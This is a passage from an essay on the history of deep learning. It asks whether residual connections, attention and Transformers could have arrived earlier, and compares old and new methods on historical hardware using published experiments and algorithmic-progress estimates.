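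At the start of training the gates are nearly closed, so each layer mostly copies its input. Srivastava and colleagues compared highway networks with plain ones on handwritten digits, using 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers. The plain networks trained well up to 20 layers and much worse beyond that, even with scaled starting weights. Highway networks trained about equally well at every depth, and at 100 layers their training loss was more than a hundred times lower than a similar-sized plain network's.

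*Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) presents a timeline of the idea. In the essay that akmaier discusses, Schmidhuber dates residual learning to 1991, 24 years before ResNet, the network of He and colleagues. He treats Hochreiter's thesis, the LSTM, highway networks and ResNet as stages of a single invention. Schmidhuber supervised the thesis and co-wrote the LSTM and highway network papers. Akmaier largely agrees with him, but gives separate credit to those who made the idea work in practice and popularized it.

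The rule from the second section, that a residual connection adds the input unchanged, supports part of this claim. The original LSTM cell follows the rule, but only across time. The shortcuts of the 1980s don't, because their weights were learned, and neither do highway networks, because the gate scales down the input. Akmaier says that a highway network becomes a residual one when its gates go to 1. That is true of Srivastava and colleagues' more general formula, which has separate gates for *H*(*x*) and *x*. In the version they tested, letting all of *x* through removes *H*(*x*), so the layer only copies its input.

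This difference matters more in deeper networks. A path that multiplies the signal by 0.9 at each block leaves 19 percent of it after 16 blocks, the number in the 34-layer ResNet, but almost nothing after 300. In the 34-layer network, He and colleagues found that learned shortcuts gave a slightly lower error than fixed ones (24.19 percent versus 25.03), perhaps because they added weights. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) later argued that signals travel best when nothing alters them on the direct path. They moved the activation function from after each addition to inside the block, and trained a 1,001-layer network that misclassified 4.62 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

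Srivastava disputes the evidence against gates in *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, a code repository published under the name flukeskywalker. He writes that design mistakes in the 2016 paper led to wrong conclusions, and he provides programs for comparing 110-layer networks with and without gates. If he is right, the fixed path is a convenient simplification of highway networks, which strengthens Schmidhuber's case that highway and residual networks are a single idea.

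It's unclear whether ResNet was an independent rediscovery. He and colleagues call highway networks "concurrent" with their own work, but the highway paper appeared seven months earlier. They cite it as a related design and as an earlier report of degradation, and they compare their results with those in it. They may have had the idea before reading it, since two of them had already reported degradation in another paper, and they explain their design by analogy with older methods in image processing and numerical analysis that use residuals. Without a record of when they had the idea, it's safer not to count ResNet as a second discovery. But Srivastava and colleagues mention in their July paper that a similar model inspired by the LSTM had recently appeared, so other people were working on similar ideas.

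### Did anyone need very deep networks earlier?

Degradation does not require a large network. The plain networks that Srivastava and colleagues trained had only about 5,000 weights per layer. A 50-layer version that took 16-by-16-pixel images of digits as input would have about 270,000 weights. The 1990 workstation from the last section, at a million operations a second, could have trained it on 7,000 digits, with fifty passes through the data, in about a week.

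But finding out that depth itself caused the failure would have taken much longer. Srivastava and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each type of network, to make sure that the plain ones weren't failing because of poor settings. At a week per run, 100 runs would have taken the workstation almost two years. A researcher in 1990 would probably also have used sigmoids and unscaled starting weights. The vanishing gradient would then have made the network fail, which would have hidden the degradation.

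There was also little to gain from 50 layers on digits. In the best 50-layer highway network that Srivastava and colleagues trained on them, roughly the first 15 layers made most of the changes to the signal, and the later layers largely passed it along. More layers did help with photographs, but those networks needed far more arithmetic. Training He and colleagues' 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, based on the layer sizes and training schedule they report. The workstation would have needed almost 200 years. At a trillion operations a second, about the peak speed of a good graphics processor around 2012, it would take less than two hours.

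Very deep networks for photographs became practical to train only a few years before 2015. Batch normalisation, which He and colleagues used in all their plain and residual networks, was introduced in 2015. Once researchers could train networks of 20 or 30 layers and wanted deeper ones, they developed highway networks and ResNet within about a year of the first reports of degradation.

### Could the field have managed without them?

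He and colleagues' own 34-layer network without residual connections did nearly as well as two leading networks of 2014. The correct answer was missing from its five best guesses for 10.02 percent of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 9.33 and 9.15 percent for the other two. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reports that it is "not very difficult" to train competitive very deep networks for image recognition without residual connections. It also reports that the connections greatly speed up training, which it calls "alone a great argument for their use", and acknowledges that deeper networks might benefit more from them.

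In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks, the usual type for images, with 10,000 layers. They chose random starting weights that preserve the size of signals in every direction. This shows that such networks can learn, but a network that can be trained at 10,000 layers isn't necessarily more accurate than one with 50. A year later, a method called Fixup kept the residual connections but adjusted the starting weights so that very deep networks could train without batch normalisation.

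Careful starting weights, gates and residual connections can each remove much of the difficulty of training very deep networks, so no single technique was strictly necessary. Residual connections are the simplest to use. In any given year, researchers were more likely to find at least one of these solutions than to find residual connections in particular. The hard step, if there was one, was finding any method that made very deep networks trainable.

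| Idea | Possible | First stated | First shown to work on a task people cared about | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections between layers | 1971, when Werbos had backpropagation | 2015; for time steps, 1991 by Schmidhuber's account and 1997 in the LSTM | 2015 | From 2016 |

The last two dates are close together because the contest result was hard to ignore. According to Schmidhuber, the ResNet paper had become the most cited scientific article of the century by 2025.

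The difficulty of finding the idea is a poor explanation for the 18-year gap between the LSTM and highway networks, since Schmidhuber's group had the LSTM throughout. When Srivastava and colleagues first tried to train very deep layered networks, they used a block that closely resembled an LSTM with its time steps laid out as layers, and it worked. They then simplified it into the highway layer, which still had a learned gate. Seven months later, Kaiming He and colleagues published a version without a gate.

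## Was attention late?

Attention was either fifty years late or hardly late at all, depending on which method counts as the first version. Statisticians published a similar weighted average in 1964, Schmidhuber published a closely related method in 1991, and translation researchers in Montreal published the version that led to current language models in 2014.

### Three words

Suppose a network is processing the sentence "dogs chase cats" and updates its representation of "chase" using the whole sentence. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and uses learned weights to compute three more lists from it, called the query, key and value. A word's query represents the information from the rest of the sentence that would help update it, its key is what the network compares queries with, and its value is what the word contributes to the result.

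Let the query for "chase" be (1, 1). Its score with a key is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, so the key (2, 0) gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2.

| Word | Key | Score *s* | e^*s* | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| chase | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |
| cats | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The softmax function computes the weights by dividing each e^*s* by the sum of all three, 11.11, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (2.75, 0.58). Most of it comes from "dogs", which would help a network that has to identify who is chasing.

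Every step in attention is smooth, so backpropagation can train the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. If the network took only the value of the highest-scoring word, a small change in a score would usually leave the output unchanged, so the slopes would be zero, as they were with the threshold neurons of the 1960s.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, also divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, for the same reason that starting weights are scaled. A sum of 64 independent products of typical size 1 has a typical size of 8, and softmax turns a gap of 8 between two scores into weights that differ by a factor of about 3,000. Softmax is then almost flat, so hardly any error signal gets through.

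Each word has its own query, so three words need nine scores and a thousand words need a million. Doubling the length of a text quadruples this computation, but doubles the computation in a recurrent network. For *n* words represented by *d* numbers each, Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a layer needs roughly *n*²*d* operations for attention and *nd*² for a recurrent network. With *d* = 512, attention needs about 17 times less computation for a sentence of 30 words and about 20 times more for a text of 10,000.

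### The weighted average of 1964

Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a way of predicting a quantity from similar cases. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) explains that their method takes an average that gives more weight to the most relevant cases. In an estimate of a house's price, for example, recent sales of houses of a similar size could count most. The size of the new house is then the query, the sizes of the other houses are the keys, and their prices are the values.

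The formulas are closely related, and *Transformer Meets Twicing* (2025) derives attention from this estimator. A common choice makes each weight proportional to exp(−|*q* − *k*|²/2σ²), which falls as the distance between query *q* and key *k* grows. The squared distance equals |*q*|² − 2*q*·*k* + |*k*|². The first term is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their total. If all the keys have the same length, the last term cancels too, and the weights are a softmax of the scores *q*·*k*/σ².

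But this method has no learned queries or keys. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that the method judges similarity by distance alone, while attention learns from the task which similarities matter. Nobody could have built an attention network from the 1964 papers, so by the rule applied to ReLU they don't count as a first statement of attention.

Some neural-network researchers of the 1960s took another approach to the problem, using memories that retrieved stored patterns resembling an input. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) note in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that these memories linked given patterns by fixed rules and did not learn which patterns to store.

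### Schmidhuber's fast weights

A network's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. In 1991, Schmidhuber introduced fast weight programmers, in which one network learns by gradient descent to change the weights of another while reading a sequence. At each step, the first network produces two lists of numbers, now called a key and a value. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and adds the resulting table to the second network's weights.

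After three steps, applying that table to a query *q* gives

(*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + *v*₃*k*₃ᵀ)*q* = *v*₁(*k*₁·*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*q*) + *v*₃(*k*₃·*q*).

The right-hand side is attention without the softmax, with the raw scores as weights. For "dogs chase cats" it gives 2 × (4, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) + 0 × (1, 1) = (8, 2). This is a weighted sum rather than an average, since the weights add up to 3, and some weights could be negative with other numbers.

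Schlag and colleagues proved this equivalence for a simplified form of both methods. The 1991 equations also passed the table through an activation function at every step, and they used the input itself as the query instead of computing a separate one. Schmidhuber's essay *Deep Learning* (2019, updated several times since) describes the 1991 system as an "unnormalized linear Transformer". He also co-wrote the equivalence paper, but he was not the first to notice the link. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues with showing that fast weights match unnormalised attention in 2016, when attention was already well known.

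Without softmax, the table of fast weights stays the same size however long the text is, so computation grows only in proportion to length. But stored items interfere with one another unless their keys are at right angles, and when each key has only two numbers, at most two keys can be at right angles to each other. In the example, using the key for "dogs" as a query retrieves four parts of the value for "dogs" mixed with two parts of the value for "cats". Softmax would give "dogs" 87 percent of the weight. By the strict rule used for residual connections, fast weights are a related technique and deserve separate credit, though they are much closer to attention than kernel regression is.

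### A sentence in one vector

In 2013 and 2014, several groups began translating whole sentences with neural networks. One recurrent network, the encoder, compressed the sentence into a single list of numbers, or vector. A second, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector one word at a time. The vector was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) showed that their network's translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. On English-to-French sentences without unknown words, the network scored 23.5, against 35.6 for Moses, a conventional system that pieces together translated phrases. The gap was smaller on sentences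 of 10 to 20 words, where the network scored 27.0 and Moses 35.4. They suspected that the vector was too small to hold a long sentence.

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, their decoder scores every source word, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. The decoder's current state is the query, and each source vector is both key and value. The scores come from a small neural network rather than a sum of products.

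| Training sentences | One fixed vector | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| Up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

These are BLEU scores on all the test sentences. With attention, the scores of the network trained on sentences of up to 50 words did not decline even on test sentences of 50 words or more. In one test sentence of about 40 words, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The fixed-vector network ended its translation with a phrase meaning "based on his state of health", while the attention network translated the whole sentence correctly.

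Attention improved results on 2014 hardware without extra training time. Each of the four networks trained for about 110 hours on one graphics processor. In the 50-word comparison, the attention network completed fewer than half as many updates in that time as the network without attention, yet scored nine points higher. After 252 hours it reached 28.45. Moses scored higher overall, at 33.30, but the attention network was slightly ahead on sentences with no unknown words (36.15 against 35.63).

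Another way to overcome the limits of the fixed vector was to use a larger network. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, represented each sentence by 8,000 numbers and fed in the source words in reverse order, which put the beginning of the sentence next to the beginning of its translation. Reversal alone raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6, and the network translated long sentences well. An average of five such networks reached 34.8. But training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), from the same month, proposed a third remedy, which was to cut long sentences into clauses and translate them separately.

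Attention did not fully solve the problem of long sentences either. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) tested a later attention system and found that it translated better than a phrase-based system overall, but worse on sentences of 60 or more word pieces. Beyond 80 pieces, its translations were much too short.

### Was someone about to find it?

Dzmitry Bahdanau described how he arrived at attention in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. He had joined Bengio's laboratory as an intern and doubted that a sentence would fit into a vector. His first idea was to move one cursor through the source sentence and another through the translation, and to sum over all their possible paths. Cho recognised this as equivalent to an earlier model by Alex Graves. Bahdanau had five weeks of his internship left and thought it would be too hard to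 build. He tried moving both cursors forward in step, which sort of worked. Then he remembered how his eyes had gone back and forth between the two texts in translation exercises at school, and he decided to let the network learn where to look, which worked on the first try.

In SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho recalls that Bahdanau came in one morning and explained the idea on paper. Cho says he could sense at once that it would work, whereas Hinton took more than a year to come round to backpropagation. If these memories are accurate, a capable person needed only weeks to find attention once he had the right problem, and a colleague recognised its value within minutes.

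Others were working on similar mechanisms. Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes a network that converts typed text into handwriting. At each pen movement, it takes a weighted sum of the characters, with the largest weights near the one it is writing. The weights depend on a character's position rather than its content, and the most heavily weighted region can only move forward through the text. That suits handwriting, but Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that translation often requires reordering words.

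In October 2014, about seven weeks after the Montreal paper, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) presented a network with an external memory. To read from it, the network produces a key, compares it with every row of the memory, applies a softmax to the similarities and averages the rows using the resulting weights. This is full content-based attention, although the network was meant to learn simple procedures such as copying and sorting. Graves and colleagues cite the Montreal paper as a precursor, so their paper alone can't show that they found the mechanism independently. But seven weeks is very little time to design and test such a system, and Bahdanau regards the mechanism as the same idea reached for different reasons.

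The memory networks that Jason Weston and colleagues introduced in 2014 are a weaker match. As *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) explains, these networks answer a question by retrieving the highest-scoring stored sentence, and training them requires labels that mark the relevant sentences. The labels were necessary because selecting a single sentence gives no useful gradient. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) replaced that selection with a softmax average, which removed the need for those labels.

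Under the strict rule, the cluster contains two versions of the same mechanism, published within two months of each other, and two near relatives. If attention were an idea found once every 23 years, the chance of a second discovery within two months would have been about 0.7 percent. The field was growing quickly, which raises that figure, but the short gap is still evidence against attention having been hard to find. Bahdanau believes that others would soon have found it without him, and that it was delayed by the lack of graphics processors fast enough to make people take deep learning seriously. His view is more persuasive than most claims about priority because it reduces his own credit.

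### Removing the recurrent network

For the next three years, most researchers added attention to recurrent networks. The Transformer then removed the recurrent part. In Bahdanau's system, the decoder averages over the words of another sentence. The Transformer also uses self-attention, which averages over words in the same sentence, so the representation of "chase" in "dogs chase cats" can include information from "dogs" and "cats".

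This change made training much easier to spread across many processors. A recurrent network must compute its state after word 29 before its state after word 30, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the backward pass has the same problem. Self-attention processes all the words in a layer at once, using large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do efficiently. It also connects any two words in one step, so an error signal doesn't have to pass through every word between them.

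Self-attention ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" would give each word the same output as "dogs chase cats". Vaswani and colleagues therefore add a pattern of numbers that marks each word's position. They also run eight sets of queries, keys and values in parallel, because a single average blurs different kinds of information. Every attention step has a residual connection around it, and small networks that use ReLU sit between these steps.

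| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Estimated training cost for German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, several networks combined | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, several networks combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big Transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The base version took 12 hours and beat every earlier system on German, but fell well short of the best ones on French. The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the text, and the lower figure would put it slightly behind the two combined systems. Vaswani and colleagues estimated training computation by multiplying training time by processor speed, so their figures measure the machine capacity each system occupied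 rather than the arithmetic it performed. All these systems were large for their time, so the comparison can't show how a much smaller Transformer would have done.

### Two separate delays

The 23 years from fast weights to the Montreal paper were mostly due to a lack of neural translation systems, affordable computing and text, rather than to how hard attention was to think of. Apart from one attempt in 1997, the examples of neural translation that Bahdanau and colleagues cite begin in 2013. Until then, hardly anyone had a sentence vector whose limits they could notice. Training such a system was also far too expensive. By the rule of thumb in Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, or about 40,000 times cheaper between 1991 and 2014. At that rate, a 1991 machine of the same price would have needed more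 than 1,100 years for the 252-hour training run. The text was missing too, since more than 40 percent of the 850 million words available to the Montreal group came from crawled collections.

Neglect may still explain why researchers did not develop fast weights further on small problems. Schmidhuber writes that few people were interested in his laboratory's work at the time.

A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the three-year gap between 2014 and 2017. By 2014, Sutskever and colleagues had already trained a model on eight graphics processors for ten days. If each processor sustained 2.8 trillion operations a second, the speed of the slowest type Vaswani and colleagues list, the eight could have performed about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, nearly six times what the base Transformer needed. At that speed, they could have trained the base Transformer in about 41 hours.

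Part of the delay came from other missing ideas, such as residual connections between layers, which appeared only in 2015. The rest probably came from not seeing that attention alone could be enough. Bahdanau says in his email that he lacked the foresight to use it as a network's basic operation. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, had co-written *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), which used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That model achieved record results with almost ten times fewer parameters than earlier work, even though it ignored word order. Other groups were replacing recurrent networks with convolutional ones such as ConvS2S.

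Imperfect versions of the Transformer also worked well, whereas a nearly correct combination wouldn't open one of Hanson's locks. On a German development set, the base Transformer scored 25.8, a version with a single set of queries, keys and values scored 24.9, and one with two layers instead of six scored 23.7. Someone who got several details wrong would still have seen that the approach was promising.

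| Idea | Possible | First stated | First shown to work on a task people cared about | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with softmax weights | 1971, when Werbos had backpropagation | 2014; 1991 for the unnormalised linear relative | 2014 | By 2017, within recurrent networks |
| Transformer | 2015, with residual connections | 2017, after a simpler model in 2016 | 2017 | By 2021 |

The 1971 date means only that someone could have written down and trained a tiny attention network by then. For translation, the relevant starting point is 2013, about a year before attention appeared.

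## Would these ideas have paid off on older computers?

A computer from the 1970s can train a small attention network. *ATTN/11*, by dbrll, describes a one-layer Transformer with 1,216 adjustable numbers for the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) explains that fixed-point arithmetic and lookup tables let it fit into 32 kilobytes of memory. After five and a half minutes of training on a real PDP-11/34A, the model reversed rows of eight digits without a mistake. dbrll had already written a program that learns XOR by backpropagation on machines from 1965 and 1970.

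The project shows that attention was possible on such a machine, but it doesn't show that anyone would have had a reason to use it. Reversing eight digits doesn't require attention, since a single layer of 6,400 weights could do it by copying each digit to the mirrored position. Showing that attention would have been worth using requires comparing it with the alternatives of the day. Several people have run such comparisons, either by testing new methods under old limits or by running old methods on new machines.

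### Modern methods on a digit reader from 1989

In 1989 LeCun and colleagues published one of the first practical uses of backpropagation, a network that read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had 9,760 adjustable numbers and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 and trained it in 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images no longer seem to exist, so he used shrunken images from MNIST, a later collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. He used the same number of images as the original, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

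Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, without enlarging the network or collecting more data.

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the data | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy, a different measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
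| Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and ReLU | 80 | 32 |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, cite this 60 percent fall in errors as a sign of how much training methods have improved. It required a longer training run, which Karpathy estimates would have taken almost twelve days in 1989 instead of three, but a laboratory could have managed that.

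The delayed ideas contributed little to the improvement. Karpathy saw no substantial gain when he changed only the activation function, from tanh to ReLU. LeCun's group had already scaled the starting weights to the number of inputs. A small attention network with about as many weights and operations did worse than the 1989 design. Karpathy thinks residual connections matter only in much larger networks. The largest gain came from shifting the images by a pixel, which LeCun's group could have done on their own machine.

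More data also helped. With 50,000 training images instead of 7,291, the old methods misread 54 digits and the modern ones 24. But a larger collection would have been hard to use fully without a faster computer. Karpathy trained the old network for 100 passes through the 50,000 images, which would have taken about three months at the speed of the 1989 workstation.

Karpathy had the benefit of hindsight, so his result is an upper estimate of what someone in 1989 could have achieved in a few attempts. The test set has only 2,007 digits, and on another set of that size, the count of 82 errors could easily be nine higher or lower by chance. The effects of the first two changes are therefore hard to tell from luck, but the fall from 82 errors to 32 is too large to explain that way.

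### Old backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested the opposite case, an old method on newer hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they used plain backpropagation on a graphics card to train five networks of different sizes. The best had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error of 0.35 percent. The best earlier results, 0.39 and 0.40 percent, had come from more complicated methods.

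Training that network took 114.5 hours on the card. An ordinary processor, about 40 times slower, would have needed about 190 days. Cireşan and colleagues put the number of weight updates at more than 10¹⁵ per network. If each update takes about six operations, a 1990 workstation doing a million operations a second would have needed almost two centuries.

One ingredient, the method for warping images, dated only from 2003. At the start of each pass, Cireşan's program rotated, stretched and warped all the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. All five networks were trained this way, so the experiment can't show how much of the result came from the altered images and how much from the size of the networks. Cireşan and colleagues credit the constant supply of new images with preventing such large networks from overfitting.

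Depth reduced the error modestly, from 0.49 percent for a network with two hidden layers and 1.3 million weights to 0.44 percent for one with nine hidden layers. Even the two-layer network would have taken more than a month to train on an ordinary processor of 2010. A researcher in 1990 could not have finished training it, even if convinced that the method would work. Cireşan and colleagues conclude that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, and the running times support this conclusion for large networks trained by plain backpropagation.

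### Chess and logic programs

Hippke's 2020 blog post *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a test of this kind with a chess program instead of a neural network. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could search per move to match the speeds of old computers. Hippke estimated that on a home computer from 1994, it would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

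A year later, Hippke repeated the estimate in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors, and got 1997 instead. The chess programs in use at the time reached that level on home computers in about 2006, so better algorithms were worth about ten years of faster hardware.

The advantage shrinks on still slower machines. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm. Halving the number of positions Stockfish searched per move from 17.5 million lowered its rating by 14 points, which would give the faster side an expected score of 52 percent. Halving it from about 8,500 lowered the rating by 335 points, for an expected score of 87 percent. These figures are rough for the oldest machines, because Hippke simulated those machines with a modern amount of memory. Hippke also found that a neural-network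 chess program lost more strength on slow processors than Stockfish did.

Hippke ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, giving a 2013 version of Stockfish more time until it matched a 2021 version. The older version needed 32 times as much computation. Good home processors had become about eight times faster in those years, enough to close 30 to 50 percent of the gap. The games were all very short, so the proportions might differ at tournament speed.

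In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) used a real computer from 1999 to test SAT-solving programs, which find out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The researchers gave 200 formulas to three programs from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes per formula. The table shows the average number solved.

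| Programs | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new programs on the old computer did slightly better than the old programs on the new one, so two decades of software progress helped at least as much as two decades of hardware progress. The new programs' advantage was also larger on the faster hardware. They solved 41 more problems than the old programs on the 1999 machine and 111 more on the 2019 machine. Someone who had invented the new methods in 1999 would therefore have seen a clear benefit, though a much smaller one than people see today. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems and programs could give different results. They chose problems that would still challenge modern programs, which may favour the newer programs.

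### Gains that grow with scale

For language models, researchers measure a new method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 5. A scale-dependent gain increases with the amount of compute and may be small or absent on less powerful computers.

Ho and colleagues used published results for about 230 language models to estimate the total gain from new methods. They fitted a formula in which each year's new methods have the same effect as multiplying the network's size and its data by a fixed factor. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. On this trend, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

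Ho and colleagues warn that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models, and they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They don't claim that the factor of 22,000 applies at every scale, which would mean that a 1990s computer with 2023 methods would do as well as one 22,000 times faster with 2014 methods.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first tested the methods by training versions of a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changing one component at a time. They measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

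| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position marks | The position marks of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Other schedules for the step size | | Under 1.05 |

Each of these changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate estimates predicts 21.7. Tests that remove one idea from a current network may exaggerate that idea's value. Gundlach and colleagues compare such a test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would work worse there than in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the test would make the modern engine seem more important than it is.

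They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, up to 29 million weights. They measured performance by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. With ten times as much compute, the remaining loss fell by about 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM, so the Transformer's lead grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. According to the fitted lines, it would need about 77 times less at the amounts of compute people used in 2017.

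By contrast, the components researchers had added to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed how quickly the loss fell with scale. The only other scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identified was a better rule, from 2022, for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. By their formula, the rule saves about 7 percent of the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP but makes training 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023.

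At that level, their estimates are 352 for the Transformer, 3.7 for the better rule and about 2.6 for everything else, for a combined factor of 3,360. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. Better data, better ways of dividing text into pieces and errors in the fitted lines could explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to ten years of hardware progress.

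The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments lasting a few days to budgets many thousands of times larger. With the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would fall to 485 if the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The growth from 7.9 to 29 is more certain because it lies within the tested range.

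When a gain depends on scale, the measured pace of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose someone trains a larger Transformer every year, always with the same improved design, which needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer. The gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, even though the design hasn't changed.

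### Helpful at one size, harmful at another

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had earlier divided advances into two groups. A compute-independent advance helps by a similar factor at small and large computing budgets, while a compute-dependent one helps mostly at large budgets and may do harm at small ones. The researchers tested five methods in language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights, training each for 50,000 steps.

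| Method | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position marks | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganises the same arithmetic to suit graphics processors, so it saves time but almost no FLOP. Sparse attention relates each word to only some of the earlier words. In multi-query attention, several sets of queries share one set of keys and values, which mainly saves memory when the finished model is used. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute. A researcher with only the smaller model would have rejected the last two methods.

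Two model sizes so close together are weak evidence for a trend. The published figures for the larger model also conflict. Multi-query and sparse attention each ended with a lower loss than the model without them, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition. If the losses are right, these two methods improved even more with size than the table shows. The methods in the first group were not independent of scale either, since their combined gain fell by almost half from the smaller model to the larger one.

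In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. This figure rests mainly on an estimated gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, which comes from a study by Sanderson and colleagues that Josephson worked on. They didn't measure the gain themselves but calculated it from the training compute published by Vaswani and colleagues, comparing one Transformer with several earlier networks working together. Part of the gain therefore comes from training one network instead of several. Gundlach and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence that the Transformer is a compute-dependent advance.

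### Attention on a 1991 budget

The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted start at 10¹⁶ FLOP. At ten million operations a second, a generous figure for a 1991 workstation, a machine would need about 32 years to do that many. In two weeks it could do 1.2 × 10¹³, about 1/800 of that.

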